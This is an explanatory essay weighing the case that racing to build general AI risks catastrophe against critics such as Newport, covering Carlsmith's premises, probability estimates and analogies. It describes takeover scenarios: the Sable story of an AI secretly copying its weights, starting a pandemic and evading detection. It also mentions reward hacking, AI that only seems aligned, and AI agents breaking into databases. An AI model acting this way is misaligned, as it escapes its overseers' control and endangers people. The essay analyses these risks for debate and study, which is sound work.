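# The argument that racing to build general AI is dangerous, and the objection that it skips technical steps

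## The argument in plain words and the terms it uses

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive tasks. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and several other companies are competing to build it. Many AI researchers think that rushing to build it could kill everyone or leave humanity permanently unable to steer its own future. Critics say their argument, which fits on a page, is too short because it leaves out the technical steps that would lead from today's chatbots to the end of the world.

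### The terms

AGI has no single agreed definition. In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) defines "full" AGI as a system that performs essentially all human cognitive tasks at or above the level of top experts, which no single person can do. He also reads the letters as autonomy, generality and intelligence, and argues that the danger lies in systems that combine all three. He cites leaked documents in which OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly defined AGI as AI that generates $100 billion for OpenAI. So two people who expect "AGI in five years" may be expecting quite different things.

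Superintelligence is a stage beyond general AI. It means AI that is far more capable than the best people at nearly all cognitive tasks, including science, persuasion and military planning.

Today's leading systems are large language models (LLMs), neural networks that developers train on large amounts of text and then, usually, on tasks. When an LLM only answers questions, any action is up to the user. If developers connect the same model to a web browser or let it run code, and feed the results back to it, it becomes an agent, a system that takes a series of actions towards a goal with little human input at each step. Aguirre treats autonomy as a matter of degree, ranging from passive tools to autonomous agents.

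Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) describes a simple failure in which developers wanted a program to win a computer race but rewarded it for game points. The program learned to go round in circles collecting points instead of heading for the finish. Aguirre splits the problem into three parts: working out what "we" want (and who "we" are), getting a system to act accordingly and consistently, and getting it to care about those wants rather than merely behave as if it did. The last is the hardest to check from outside, because an observer would see good behaviour in either case.

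### How developers train a model

A conventional program is a list of instructions that somebody wrote. A neural network is a mathematical function containing billions or trillions of adjustable numbers, called weights, which determine how it turns an input into an output. The weights start random, so the first outputs are gibberish.

Training then goes roughly like this. The network receives a piece of text, say "the capital of France is", and assigns a probability to every possible next word. Suppose it gives "Paris" the probability p. The training program computes a penalty, the loss L = −log p, which is near zero when p is close to 1 and grows large as p approaches 0. For each weight w, the program works out how L would change if w moved slightly, and shifts w in the direction that lowers the loss:

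w(new) = w(old) − η × ∂L/∂w

Here η is a small step size. The program repeats this across an enormous body of text. Aguirre estimates that training the leading models of early 2025 took about 10^25 to 10^26 arithmetic operations. If every person on Earth did one calculation every five seconds without a break, they would need around a billion years to do that many.

The resulting model predicts text well but makes a poor assistant. Developers then ask people to rate its answers, or check automatically whether its code runs and its calculations are correct. They adjust the weights again to make high-scoring answers more likely.

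This is what people mean when they call modern AI "grown, not crafted". AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) compares training to growing a plant, which a gardener can do by providing water, soil and sunlight without knowing much about DNA. Engineers choose the network's design, the training text and the scoring rule, but they don't write code that sets what the finished system will aim at. They can read every weight and still be unable to tell from the numbers how the system will behave in a new situation.

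The metaphor describes the method accurately, but some who use it try to conclude more from it than it supports. It shows that developers shape goals only indirectly, but not whether those goals will turn out wrong. A farmer who knows no genetics, for example, can still grow wheat from wheat seed.

### The five premises

The plain argument, as later sections will call it, runs as follows.

1. Companies are trying to build AI that exceeds people at most cognitive tasks.
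2. They may succeed soon.
3. Nobody can reliably choose such a system's goals, or check what they are.
4. A system with the wrong goals and superior ability could permanently disempower people or kill them.
5. Competition keeps developers from slowing down until somebody has fixed the problem in premise 3.

Therefore, racing to build AGI is dangerous.

Premise 1 concerns only what the companies aim to build, not whether they will succeed, and their own statements support it. Aguirre notes that OpenAI's charter names AGI as its goal, and DeepMind set out to "solve intelligence". *奥特曼押注2028* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 新智元, describes a plan that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published in June 2026. The plan's three aims are an automated AI researcher, a faster economy and a "personal AGI" for everyone on Earth. Chen (2026) reports in *OpenAI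 says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* that by September the company said that it had reached an earlier target, an automated research "intern", and hoped to have the full researcher by March 2028.

Premise 2 is a forecast, and a person can reject it while accepting much of the rest. The Brookings commentary of July 2025 called it "extremely risky" to develop generally intelligent systems before researchers make progress on misalignment, but set the worry aside for the time being because such systems seemed remote. One reason it gave was that no evidence showed AI agents were close to doing AI research even at the level of an ordinary human technician. OpenAI announced its research intern fourteen months later, which removes a reason for doubting premise 2 but does not prove it.

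Premise 3 combines a fact about the present with a forecast. OpenAI acknowledged the fact in July 2023, when it set up a team to work on the problem and wrote that "we don't have a solution for steering or controlling a potentially superintelligent AI". The passage appears in *The Problem*, a long statement of the case by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has worked on alignment for two decades. The forecast is that developers will still have no solution when the first such system arrives. That depends on how hard the problem is and on how much time developers allow themselves, which premise 5 addresses.

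Premise 4 is conditional. It doesn't imply that anyone will build such a system, so someone who thinks AGI is a century away can accept it. It also contains the word "could", and one of the main disputes is over how much one can conclude from that word.

Premise 5 combines a fact, that the companies compete, with a causal claim about what they would do if they didn't. Constantin (2026) reported on 30 November, in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, would like the labs to agree on a limit to how far AI may surpass people, and to have protections ready before each increase. The proposal fits premise 5, because a company content to hold back alone would have less need for its rivals to agree. But if the labs did agree, and kept to the agreement, premise 5 would be false.

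The argument's main technical claims are premises 3 and 4. Without premise 5, the argument would still support being careful, but it would give little reason to oppose racing in particular.

### Where the argument comes from

Aguirre's list of people who have given the warning starts with Alan Turing, who said in a 1951 lecture that we should at some stage expect machines to take control. The mathematician I. J. Good, who had been chief statistician in Turing's wartime code-breaking team, gave the idea its classic form in 1965. He defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, and reasoned that it could design still better machines, which would set off an "intelligence explosion". He added that it would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Bostrom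 (2014) quotes the passage with this proviso in *Superintelligence*, but many later quotations leave it out.

*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) opens its abstract with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. Good also thought it more probable than not that one would be built in the twentieth century, which did not happen. He gives half a sentence to the premise that gives the modern argument its force, that nobody knows how to keep the machine docile.

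Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, devoted a book to that half-sentence. He argued that the first superintelligence might gain a decisive advantage over everyone else, that a system with almost any level of intelligence could have almost any final goal, and that most final goals give a system reason to acquire resources, including those that people need to live. From these theses he concluded that the first superintelligence could have both the power and the reason to do things that lead to human extinction. His conclusion is close to premise 4 and includes some of premise 3. He reached it by reasoning about goals in general, years before LLMs became the leading approach.

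In 2023 the argument spread beyond the specialist literature. In March the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The letter has drawn 31,810 signatures, but no pause followed. It described labs in an "out-of-control race" to build systems that nobody, not even their makers, can predict or "reliably control". That sentence contains both premise 5 and premise 3.

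Two months later, the Center for AI Safety published its *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence that calls reducing the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The New York Times reported in *AI Poses Risk of Extinction, Industry Leaders Warn* that more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers signed it, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement contains no mechanism, probability or call to stop. Because it is so short, people who disagree about nearly every premise except the fourth could easily sign it. It shows that some people inside the field share the worry, but it isn't evidence of much else.

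The texts from 2025 are more explicit. Aguirre's March essay centres on the race and lists a wider range of dangers than the plain argument does: a few companies absorbing most economic and political power, mass disruption of work, and war between states that fear a rival's lead. He argues that many of these dangers would remain even if somebody solved alignment. He wants governments to cap the computation that goes into AI and to favour capable tools that stay under human control.

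MIRI narrows the case to misalignment. *The Problem*, which MIRI put on its website in February 2025 and on the forum LessWrong that August, makes five key points. MIRI argues that AI progress has no ceiling at the human level, that superintelligence is very likely to behave in a goal-oriented way, and that it is very likely to have the wrong goals. It also argues that building superintelligence with the wrong goals would be lethally dangerous, and that a sufficiently aggressive policy response can avert the catastrophe. MIRI mostly writes "very likely" where the plain argument has "could", and it calls human extinction the "expected outcome" of building superintelligence with anything like the field's current understanding or methods.

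That September, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's co-founder and its president, brought the same view to a general audience in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that if any group builds a superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques" and anything like the present understanding of AI, everyone on Earth will die. They say this is not hyperbole, but that the situation is "not hopeless" because nobody has built the machine yet and people can still prevent it. The Statement on Superintelligence that autumn, for which the Future of Life Institute has gathered about 134,000 signatures, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that development will be safe and strong public support for it.

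### Two wordings, two claims

People on both sides often treat these texts as one position. Compare two short versions:

- If anyone builds superintelligence with methods like today's, it will kill everyone.
- Racing to build AGI carries an unacceptable chance of catastrophe.

Let b be the probability that somebody builds general AI with methods like today's, g the probability that such an AI, if built, has the wrong goals and nobody corrects them in time, and c the probability that an AI with uncorrected wrong goals kills or permanently disempowers people. The chance of catastrophe by this route is b × g × c.

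The "will kill everyone" version doesn't depend on b, because it begins with "if". It does need g and c to be almost 1, with c counting only deaths. Even 90% for each gives 81%, which supports "probably" but not "will". The writer Zvi Mowshowitz makes this correction in his *Book Review* of Yudkowsky and Soares, where he would put "probably" before "dies" but otherwise agrees. Campaigners sometimes make the claim stronger instead. ControlAI's *The Race to AGI* says "godlike-AIs" would wipe out humanity "by default", without the book's qualification about current techniques.

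The "unacceptable chance" version depends on b, but it can hold at much lower probabilities. Someone who gives each of the three steps a 30% probability arrives at 2.7%, or about one in 37. Whether that chance is unacceptable is a value judgement that no experiment will settle. Bostrom made this kind of argument in 2014, when he wrote that the prospect would deserve the utmost seriousness even if its probability were only moderately small.

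The choice between the two wordings is partly tactical. In his *Book Review*, Scott Alexander writes that some advocates think moderate language keeps academia, industry and government listening, while MIRI thinks the public is tired of cautious messages and may respond to a blunt one. He says both camps sincerely believe the version they promote.

A critic could refute the first version with one well-supported account of how developers could get the goals right using something like current methods. That account would refute the second version only if it were also likely enough to come true that the remaining risk would be very small.

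## The objection that technical steps are missing

When Yudkowsky discussed his book with the journalist Ezra Klein in the autumn of 2025, he explained at length why superintelligent machines would be dangerous. Cal Newport, a computer scientist who also writes for a general audience, complained in *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?* (2025) that Yudkowsky never made the case that anyone could build such a machine. Newport compared this to lecturing on fences for a cloned Tyrannosaurus without showing that anyone could clone one.

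Newport said that almost all people who worry about superintelligence, when pressed, answer that somebody will make an AI slightly smarter than people, that AI will make a smarter one, and so on. He called this a "rhetorical sleight-of-hand" because it leaves the technical steps to a machine that doesn't exist yet. *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* (Newport, 2026) is harsher. It describes this process, recursive self-improvement, as a crutch for discussing science fiction "without actually engaging with relevant technical details", although Newport thinks that belief in the race also does real damage.

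Newport objects that the argument relies on AI self-improvement without explaining how it would happen. A Sidney Harris cartoon illustrates this kind of gap. A scientist has written "Then a miracle occurs" in the middle of a blackboard of equations, and his colleague thinks he should be more explicit at that step.

He also suggests why the gap went unnoticed. For years, he says, the communities around Yudkowsky and Bostrom asked what would happen *if* a rogue AI existed. After ChatGPT came out, they began asking what would happen *when* one did, a change he attributes to a general mood of rapid progress. Whether or not that history is accurate, an argument about what would happen if a rogue AI existed needs a further premise, about what engineers can build, to show that one will exist.

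The objection fits the interview better than the book. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025), a review on the site Lawfare, lists the grounds that Yudkowsky and Soares give for expecting superintelligence at some point. They say that companies are trying to build it and stand to profit, that AI could take over AI research, and that nothing in physics keeps silicon minds below biological ones. But neither a motive nor the lack of a physical barrier explains how to build superintelligence. Automated research is the only mechanism on the list, and Newport rejects it.

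### Three separate gaps

Newport's objection is about the gap between today's systems and superhuman ability, premise 2 of the plain argument. A critic who accepted that premise could still ask why a superhuman system would have goals that nobody wanted (premise 3), or why unwanted goals would lead to catastrophe and not just to lesser harm (premise 4). People often treat these gaps as one, but someone could find one easy to cross and another impossible.

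In Deep Dish's *Highlights From the Comments on AI Doom*, a blogger who used to expect catastrophe discusses superhuman ability. Many of his readers told him that reinforcement learning, or training by reward, would turn language models into general agents. He replied that this sounded "more like a magical invocation than an actual argument". He also quotes Ben Chugg, a podcaster who works on machine learning, on a popular argument that skips the technical steps. It starts from a theorem that any function can be approximated as closely as you like by some neural network, and concludes that if the brain computes a function, some network can do what a brain does. Chugg accepts this but doesn't think it helps, because the network may have to be exponentially large and the theorem proves only that it exists, not that anyone's training run will find it. He wants people to discuss "the grimy details":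 the training data, the optimiser, and the network's size and architecture. His objection shows that the theorem isn't enough, but only experiments can settle whether training will find such a network.

The blogger dotterrer answers Newport differently in *In Defense of Superintelligence*, arguing that a slowdown in LLMs would affect when superintelligence arrives, not whether it can. Yudkowsky has been worried since 2003, when nobody could train deep networks effectively, so his view never depended on LLMs. This is a fair reply, but Yudkowsky and Soares limit their main claim to techniques "remotely like" current ones. If superintelligence comes from a quite different technique, evidence from today's training about an AI's goals, good or bad, may not carry over.

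Kraus is mostly concerned with the other two gaps. The first of his three questions is how hard alignment is. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that it is far beyond anything people now know how to do, and that an AI clever enough to find the answer alone would be too dangerous to trust. Kraus finds it hard to rule out an intermediate AI that can produce useful ideas about alignment while being "aligned enough to consistently avoid murdering people".

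Kraus's second question is whether a misaligned AI would win. The book's answer is a three-chapter story about an AI named Sable, which secretly copies its weights, starts a pandemic and eventually covers the Earth with power plants. Kraus notes that people could have made most of these steps harder. The researchers could have worried more when Sable began to think in a language they couldn't read, and its makers could have guarded the weights better. Cheap models could have checked its messages for signs of malice.

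The third is what will happen before anyone builds a superhuman AI. Sable can solve the Riemann hypothesis as soon as it finishes training, yet its makers do no real safety testing, no country has meaningful AI regulation, and investigators blame its cyberattacks on human hackers. Kraus thought this implausible. By September 2026 people had already traced that summer's attacks on the company Hugging Face to AI agents in OpenAI's experiments, which Newport discusses. This supports Kraus on that detail, although recognising an attacker is far easier than stopping a much more capable one.

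### False, unsupported or merely unexplained

Someone who says that a step is missing may mean that it is false, that nobody has good evidence for it, or that nobody has explained how it would work. Newport makes the third objection when he writes that "We have no idea how to create such machines". He makes the first when he says that scaling LLMs "won't be nearly enough", and he needs his own evidence to support that claim.

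A step in an argument can have good support even if no one can explain it. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone worked out how it relieves pain. A step can also be explained without being supported. The Sable story describes in some detail how an AI could take over, which helps critics who couldn't picture that step. But the story isn't evidence that an AI would take over, so it gives critics who doubt this no reason to change their minds.

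In 2025 Newport offered some evidence about superhuman ability, writing that the best coding models struggled to produce anything more advanced than basic demos. By September 2026 he was describing LLM agents as a common technology that millions of software developers use every day with minimal issues, so that evidence no longer holds. That leaves his claim that superintelligence, if it is possible at all, is "many, many key technical innovations away", but he doesn't name any of them. If Yudkowsky has to explain how engineers would build superintelligence, Newport should also explain what is stopping them.

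### Who has to prove what

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, replied in the comments under Newport's 2025 essay. He agreed that LLMs won't lead to superintelligence and that it wouldn't arrive within five years, but he still thought Newport was wrong. If Newport believes superintelligence is impossible, or almost certainly more than twenty years away, Byrnes wants him to say so and defend it. If Newport thinks it might arrive within twenty years, Byrnes argues that this is reason enough to prepare, because people plan that far ahead for retirement and infrastructure, and they move a space heater away from the curtains without proof that it will start a fire.

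Byrnes is right about claims that something might happen. A person who makes such a claim has to show that the chance is more than negligible, but doesn't have to fill in every step. To refute the claim, a critic has to show that the overall chance is small enough to ignore, and pointing out an unproven step isn't enough to show that.

The burden of proof shifts to anyone who claims "this will happen", since one credible way out is enough to refute that claim. Kraus's review succeeds against this stronger claim. He calls it premature for Yudkowsky to have told the journalist Kevin Roose that he had a 99.5% chance of dying at the hands of AI. Kraus doesn't claim to have refuted the weaker claim, and writes that "uncertainty cuts both ways" and that even a small chance of extinction is arguably too high.

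Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, objects to judging the book this way. He says its thesis is that everyone would die, not that readers should be more than 90% sure of it. He shares the authors' pessimism, which he attributes to many years of looking for solutions without finding any. He adds that a non-expert who becomes equally pessimistic from reading one short book is probably making a mistake. This concedes a good deal to the critics, because much of the support for the authors' confidence is experience that their readers can't inspect.

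But the claim that something "might" happen can be too easy to make. Another of Newport's commenters pointed out that mind reading should also be possible in principle, since brains are physical, yet nobody seems close to it. He thought a ban on superintelligence would take little away from people, whereas a ban on stronger LLMs would deprive them of something they nearly have. The burden of proof therefore also depends on what the person making the claim wants done. A bare possibility may justify some research, but anyone who wants to halt a large industry should be able to say roughly how likely the disaster is.

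### Carlsmith's six premises

People in the field use "p(doom)" as shorthand for their best guess at the probability of an AI catastrophe. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) points out that there is no scientific way to determine this probability. A guess is more useful if its author breaks it into parts, because others can then see which part they reject.

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, did this at length for Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker. He considers AI systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as science or political strategy. They make and carry out plans. And they understand reasonably well what gaining power over people would let them do. He then gives probabilities for six premises, all dated to 2070:

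1. It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems (65%).
2. There are strong incentives to build them (80%). He leaves 20% mainly for the chance that collections of specialised tools do the work just as well.
3. It is much harder to build systems that won't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that will but still look attractive to deploy (40%). He expects ordinary testing to reveal many of the bad ones.
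4. Some deployed systems do seek power, and cause more than a trillion dollars of damage (65%). Earlier, smaller failures might prompt people to act first, but he expects less responsible developers to take the risk anyway.
5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power (40%). A trillion dollars is about six Hurricane Katrinas, which is far short of losing the world.
6. That loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it drastically reduces what humanity's future could be worth (95%).

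Multiplying them gives

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051

or about 5%. Each factor after the first is conditional. The 40% for premise 5, for example, isn't the chance that humanity loses power as seen from today. It is the chance in a world where the first four premises have already come true, so that people have built these systems, deployed misaligned ones and suffered a trillion dollars of damage. The general rule is P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A), which Carlsmith applies five times.

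In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. His note gives only the new total, but treating the first two premises as certain would by itself bring the estimate to 9.9%.

The first two premises are about the gap between today's systems and superhuman ability, the third is about unwanted goals, and the last three are about catastrophe. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) divides the argument differently. It includes a separate claim that some systems will know they are AI and whether they are in training or deployment. Researchers can check a claim like that without settling the rest.

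Two judgement calls, neither of them absurd, can change the product by a factor of thirty. If premise 3 goes up from 40% to 75% and premise 5 from 40% to 80%, the product is about 19%. If they go down instead, to 20% and 10%, it is 0.6%. Carlsmith's own low and high figures gave a range of about 1% to 40%, and he admits that his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood.

Other people have estimated probabilities for the same premises. Carlsmith's *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* reports estimates from superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting competitions. The forecaster Eli Lifland gives his own estimates in *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, and Soares gives his in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*.

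| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters, 2023 | Lifland | Soares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Feasible by 2070 | 65% | 80% | 65% | 85% |
| 2. Strong incentives | 80% | 90% | 90% | 100% |
| 3. Alignment much harder | 40% | 58% | 75% | 90% |
| 4. Trillion-dollar damage | 65% | 25% | 90% | 95% |
| 5. Humanity loses power | 40% | 5% | 80% | 95% |
| 6. Existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% | 95% | 100% |
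| Product | 5% | 0.2% | 30% | 69% |

The lowest product is more than three hundred times smaller than the highest, but hardly any of the difference comes from the gap that Newport complains about. The superforecasters thought it more likely than Carlsmith did both that such systems would become feasible and that alignment would be the harder path. Their product is low because they doubt that misaligned systems would do that much damage, and doubt even more that the damage would spread to all of humanity. Carlsmith has not moved far towards their view. He says that he didn't find their written arguments very persuasive, and that premise 6 is partly a question of ethics, where a good forecasting record counts for less.

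### The multiple-stage fallacy

Yudkowsky thinks people shouldn't estimate the chance of an outcome by multiplying the probabilities of each stage leading to it. His example is the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave each stage 50%, which put Trump's overall chance at about 2%. After Trump had passed four stages, Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets put the chance at 74%.

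Yudkowsky finds three errors in arguments of this kind. First, people don't adjust their estimates for later stages enough when they imagine that the earlier ones have happened. Second, they treat a stage as necessary when there is a way around it, though he didn't think this had much effect on Silver's forecast. Third, they dislike giving very high probabilities, so anyone can make an event look unlikely by adding stages. On this last point, Soares says that if a person tries to look reasonably uncertain about each of n steps, their final estimate tends towards 1 in 2ⁿ. That is about 1.5% for six steps and 12.5% for three, and he notes that Carlsmith's 5% lies between the two.

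The superforecasters' figures give some support to this. When they directly estimated the probability that all the premises were true, they said 1%, five times the product of their separate estimates, although some of the difference may come from multiplying medians. Carlsmith told Soares that he was considering changing premise 5, because worlds with a trillion dollars of damage and worlds where humanity loses power may overlap more than he had assumed.

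That kind of overlap can raise the chance that all the steps happen. Suppose two steps must both happen, and you think the true chance of each is equally likely to be 10% or 90%. Each then averages 50%, so if the steps are unrelated, the chance of both is 25%. But if whatever makes one step likely also makes the other likely, the chance of both is either 1% or 81%, which averages 41%.

In *Dissolving AI Risk*, Bates argues more optimistically that stacked uncertainties make low-risk worlds more likely than people think. The same example supports him when the steps are unrelated. It then gives four equally likely worlds, with risks of 1%, 9%, 9% and 81%, so the risk is below 10% in three of the four. But the average risk is still 25%, which is what matters to someone who doesn't know which world they are in.

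These criticisms don't make multiplying probabilities a mistake. Jeff Kaufman, whose estimates for cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them) Yudkowsky also attacked, replied that his probabilities were conditional, and asked for more examples before anyone called the method a fallacy. Carlsmith says that using very few premises can hide how much has to go right for an argument to hold. He said much the same when readers of the *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* raised the problem. Dividing an argument into stages also makes it easier to see which estimate new evidence should change. *My p(doom) is 17.42%* describes giving less weight to the idea that more intelligent systems would be morally better after AI systems broke into outside databases and admitted that this was wrong.

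The same dispute arose again when the blogger Bentham's Bulldog reviewed Yudkowsky and Soares's book. He multiplied the chances of things going wrong at five stages (90%, 30%, 30%, 40% and 80%) and got an overall risk of 2.6%, which he still called insane. He knew about the fallacy and said that he had conditioned each stage on the earlier ones. Harms answered that conditioning isn't enough if you then give each stage a moderate figure because it feels modest. Someone who gave humanity a 99% chance of surviving superintelligence in each of the next hundred years would sound optimistic, but those figures imply a 63% chance of extinction over the century.

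### Which outcome needs more to go right

Soares also objects that Carlsmith lists the conditions for catastrophe instead of the conditions for survival. Being cautious about the probability of each condition then lowers the estimated risk. Soares lists what must go right for humanity to reach 2070 alive. He suggests it might need at least twenty years to prepare (50%), a fairly easy alignment problem (75%) and a research culture that takes alignment seriously and is competent at it (60%). These numbers are only an illustration, but they give a 22.5% chance of survival, which is inconsistent with Carlsmith's 5% chance of catastrophe.

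His illustration has a weakness that appears on Yudkowsky's own list of errors. The three conditions may not all be necessary, since an easy alignment problem might not take twenty years to solve. Lifland has a better reason for thinking that safety has many requirements. Humanity has to reach a state in which no developer anywhere will deploy a system that disempowers people, so one well-behaved AI system isn't enough. If ten developers each have an independent 95% chance of avoiding a fatal mistake, the chance that all ten avoid it is about 60%.

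A long list of requirements doesn't by itself make failure likely. Thousands of parts must work for a rocket to reach orbit, and most launches succeed. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* argues that a long list of dangers can mislead too. Ten independent routes to disaster at 5% each give a combined risk of about 40%, but if each should have been 1%, the combined risk is just under 10%.

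In the calculation with ten developers, one mistake is enough to cause catastrophe. If people could catch a rogue system, shut it down and learn from it, catastrophe would require both a failure and a failed response, and a chain of steps like Carlsmith's would be the natural way to represent the risk. Yudkowsky and Soares think that at some point AI passes from being weak enough to study safely to being too powerful to stop, and that methods tested before that point may not work after it. Kraus says they never make clear why they expect such a sharp transition. Without one, developers could keep using each generation of AI to make the next one safer.

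Soares did give Carlsmith a reason to expect a jump. He argued that an AI that gets 90% of the way to designing a working nanomachine doesn't have 90% of the power of one that finishes. Carlsmith wasn't convinced, because the first aeroplanes flew only a few hundred feet and then improved over the years until they could cross the Atlantic. Soares's other example troubled him more. Soares thinks he could do a great deal with 100,000 hours of work by trained software engineers that he couldn't do with a million hours by six-year-olds. Carlsmith found it plausible that a model ten times larger than the last could quickly cross a gap like that.

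## Analogies used on both sides

Both sides of this dispute rely a good deal on analogies, such as Carlsmith's early aeroplanes and Soares's six-year-old programmers. Some only illustrate a claim, by showing what it means or that it isn't absurd. Others are meant as evidence, which works only if the two cases share whatever produces the outcome. A single example can show that an outcome is possible, but showing that it is likely requires explaining why the new case should turn out like the old one.

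### Ants under a skyscraper

Yudkowsky told Klein that when people build a skyscraper on an ant heap, "we're not trying to kill the ants; we're trying to build ...". Newport quotes the remark to criticise it. The builders stand for a superintelligence, the ants for people, and the skyscraper for whatever the AI is trying to achieve. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has made the same point about roads, saying that people love animals but don't ask their permission before building a highway. Truthdig's *The Madness of the Race to Build Artificial General Intelligence* quotes him at length.

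The ant analogy supports premise 4, that a system with the wrong goals and superior ability could kill people. Builders kill ants without malice, and this one example is enough to establish that harm doesn't require malice. The analogy is a response to the common objection that a machine would have no reason to hate anyone.

The analogy is much weaker as evidence for extinction. People have put up a great many buildings, and ants still live almost everywhere. The argument for extinction needs a further claim, such as that the AI would want nearly all the land and energy. The analogy also understates the danger to people in one respect. Unlike ants, which can't build a rival to humanity, people could build a second superintelligence, and Yudkowsky and Soares give this as one reason the first might get rid of them.

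Grace (2023), a researcher at AI Impacts, objects to another use of the ants, the claim that a superintelligence wouldn't trade with us because we don't trade with ants. She says ants could do plenty of useful work, and guesses that a colony of a million could clean the floor of a small cafeteria for about $5 a day in food. She argues that we don't hire them because we can't tell them what we want, but AI can talk to us. In her view, even "go over there and we won't kill you" would be a deal worth making. She concedes that AI may eventually do everything people can do, whereas ants will still fit into cracks we can't reach. Her argument therefore gives more reason to think that people would be useful to AI for a while than that they always would be.

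Another difference is that humans evolved without ants having any say in what humans want, while people are building AI themselves. The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer points out this flaw in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* and then imagines that the ants did have a say. In one of his stories, they have made humans who enjoy killing anteaters. The humans set up vast anteater farms and release the animals next to ant colonies for the satisfaction of spearing them. The ants can't grasp what an anteater farm is. Conitzer uses the story to illustrate a problem with premise 3, that people may lack the concepts to tell a superintelligence what they want. He assumes for the sake of argument that such an AI exists, so the story isn't evidence that one is coming.

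### A space probe and a jet

Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI to a space probe, and Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, compares it to a jet. Engineers have built working probes and jets, but they can't bring a probe back for repairs.

Yudkowsky's *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* describes two lost missions. The engineers of the Viking 1 lander knew that nobody could go to Mars to fix it, so they built it to accept new software by radio. In November 1982, an update meant to protect its ageing battery accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, which destroyed their only means of correcting the mistake. NASA lost the Mars Observer, which cost $813 million, three days before it was due to enter orbit. The best guess is that fuel and oxidiser leaked past a valve during eleven months of weightlessness, then exploded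 when the engine restarted. No test on Earth could have fully reproduced those conditions.

In this analogy, the launch represents the point at which AI becomes able to kill everyone, and the tests on the ground represent experiments with weaker AI. The analogy supports premise 3 by showing how a method can pass every available test and then fail when it matters. Yudkowsky and Soares add that NASA can buy another probe after a failure, but humanity wouldn't get another try.

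Viking 1 had worked on Mars for six years before the bad update, so engineers can succeed at something they can't go back and repair. Yudkowsky would reply that NASA understood the physics of its probes far better than anyone understands AI. One commenter under his essay agrees that there will be a first critical try but says the real disagreement is about how much of what developers learn from weaker AIs will still hold for stronger ones. The Mars Observer example doesn't answer that question. Yudkowsky expects that many of those lessons won't hold, because an AI that reasons well will know whether it could win. He compares this to lending someone ten dollars to find out whether you can trust them with a billion. This is also an analogy, but it at least describes a mechanism that researchers can look for in AI systems.

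In Taylor (2023), *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity*, LeCun says that asking how to make human-level AI safe is like asking in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe. Nobody had invented the turbojet yet, and after engineers did, they eventually made it "incredibly reliable and safe". The comparison challenges the forecast in premise 3, because even if nobody can make a machine safe before it exists, engineers might be able to once they have a design to work on. Gizmodo reports that he used the same comparison to argue against regulating AI now.

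He went into more detail in TIME's interview *Yann LeCun*. He said nobody in 1960 would have built the first transatlantic jet, skipped the tests and sent a thousand people across the ocean in it. Airliners became safe through decades of careful engineering. TIME's editor added a note that this process of trial and error had killed thousands of passengers. Aviation could learn from its crashes because there were always people left to investigate them, so the comparison fails if the worst AI accident leaves nobody alive to do that. LeCun doesn't expect such an accident, but he needs to support that view with something other than the history of jets.

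He also chose a technology that turned out well. Hydrogen airships carried paying passengers too, but that business ended after the Hindenburg burned in 1937. How to make them safe would have been a good question to ask in 1900.

LeCun and Yudkowsky would both refuse to board the untested jet, but they disagree about whether AI developers will get test flights. LeCun thinks they will, and says that "if you realize it's not safe, you just don't build it". He is assuming that competition wouldn't push anyone to build it anyway, which conflicts with premise 5.

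The machine he worries about already partly exists. In April he told an audience at Brown University that almost no current AI agents can predict the outcome of their actions, and that acting without being able to do so "might be dangerous" (Brown University, 2026). He still doesn't conclude that the work should stop. In a talk summarised in Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI*, he proposed a different kind of system and said that AI can be made safe by design.

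### The neighbour's experiment and the one-in-ten aircraft

The Truthdig essay describes an imaginary neighbour called Tom, an amateur chemist who says that his latest experiment may help cure cancer but also has a reasonable chance of levelling the apartment complex. The narrator calls the police. Tom stands for the AI companies, several of whose leaders have said publicly that their technology could kill everyone. The author doubts that it will, but says that you don't need to believe Tom to call the police.

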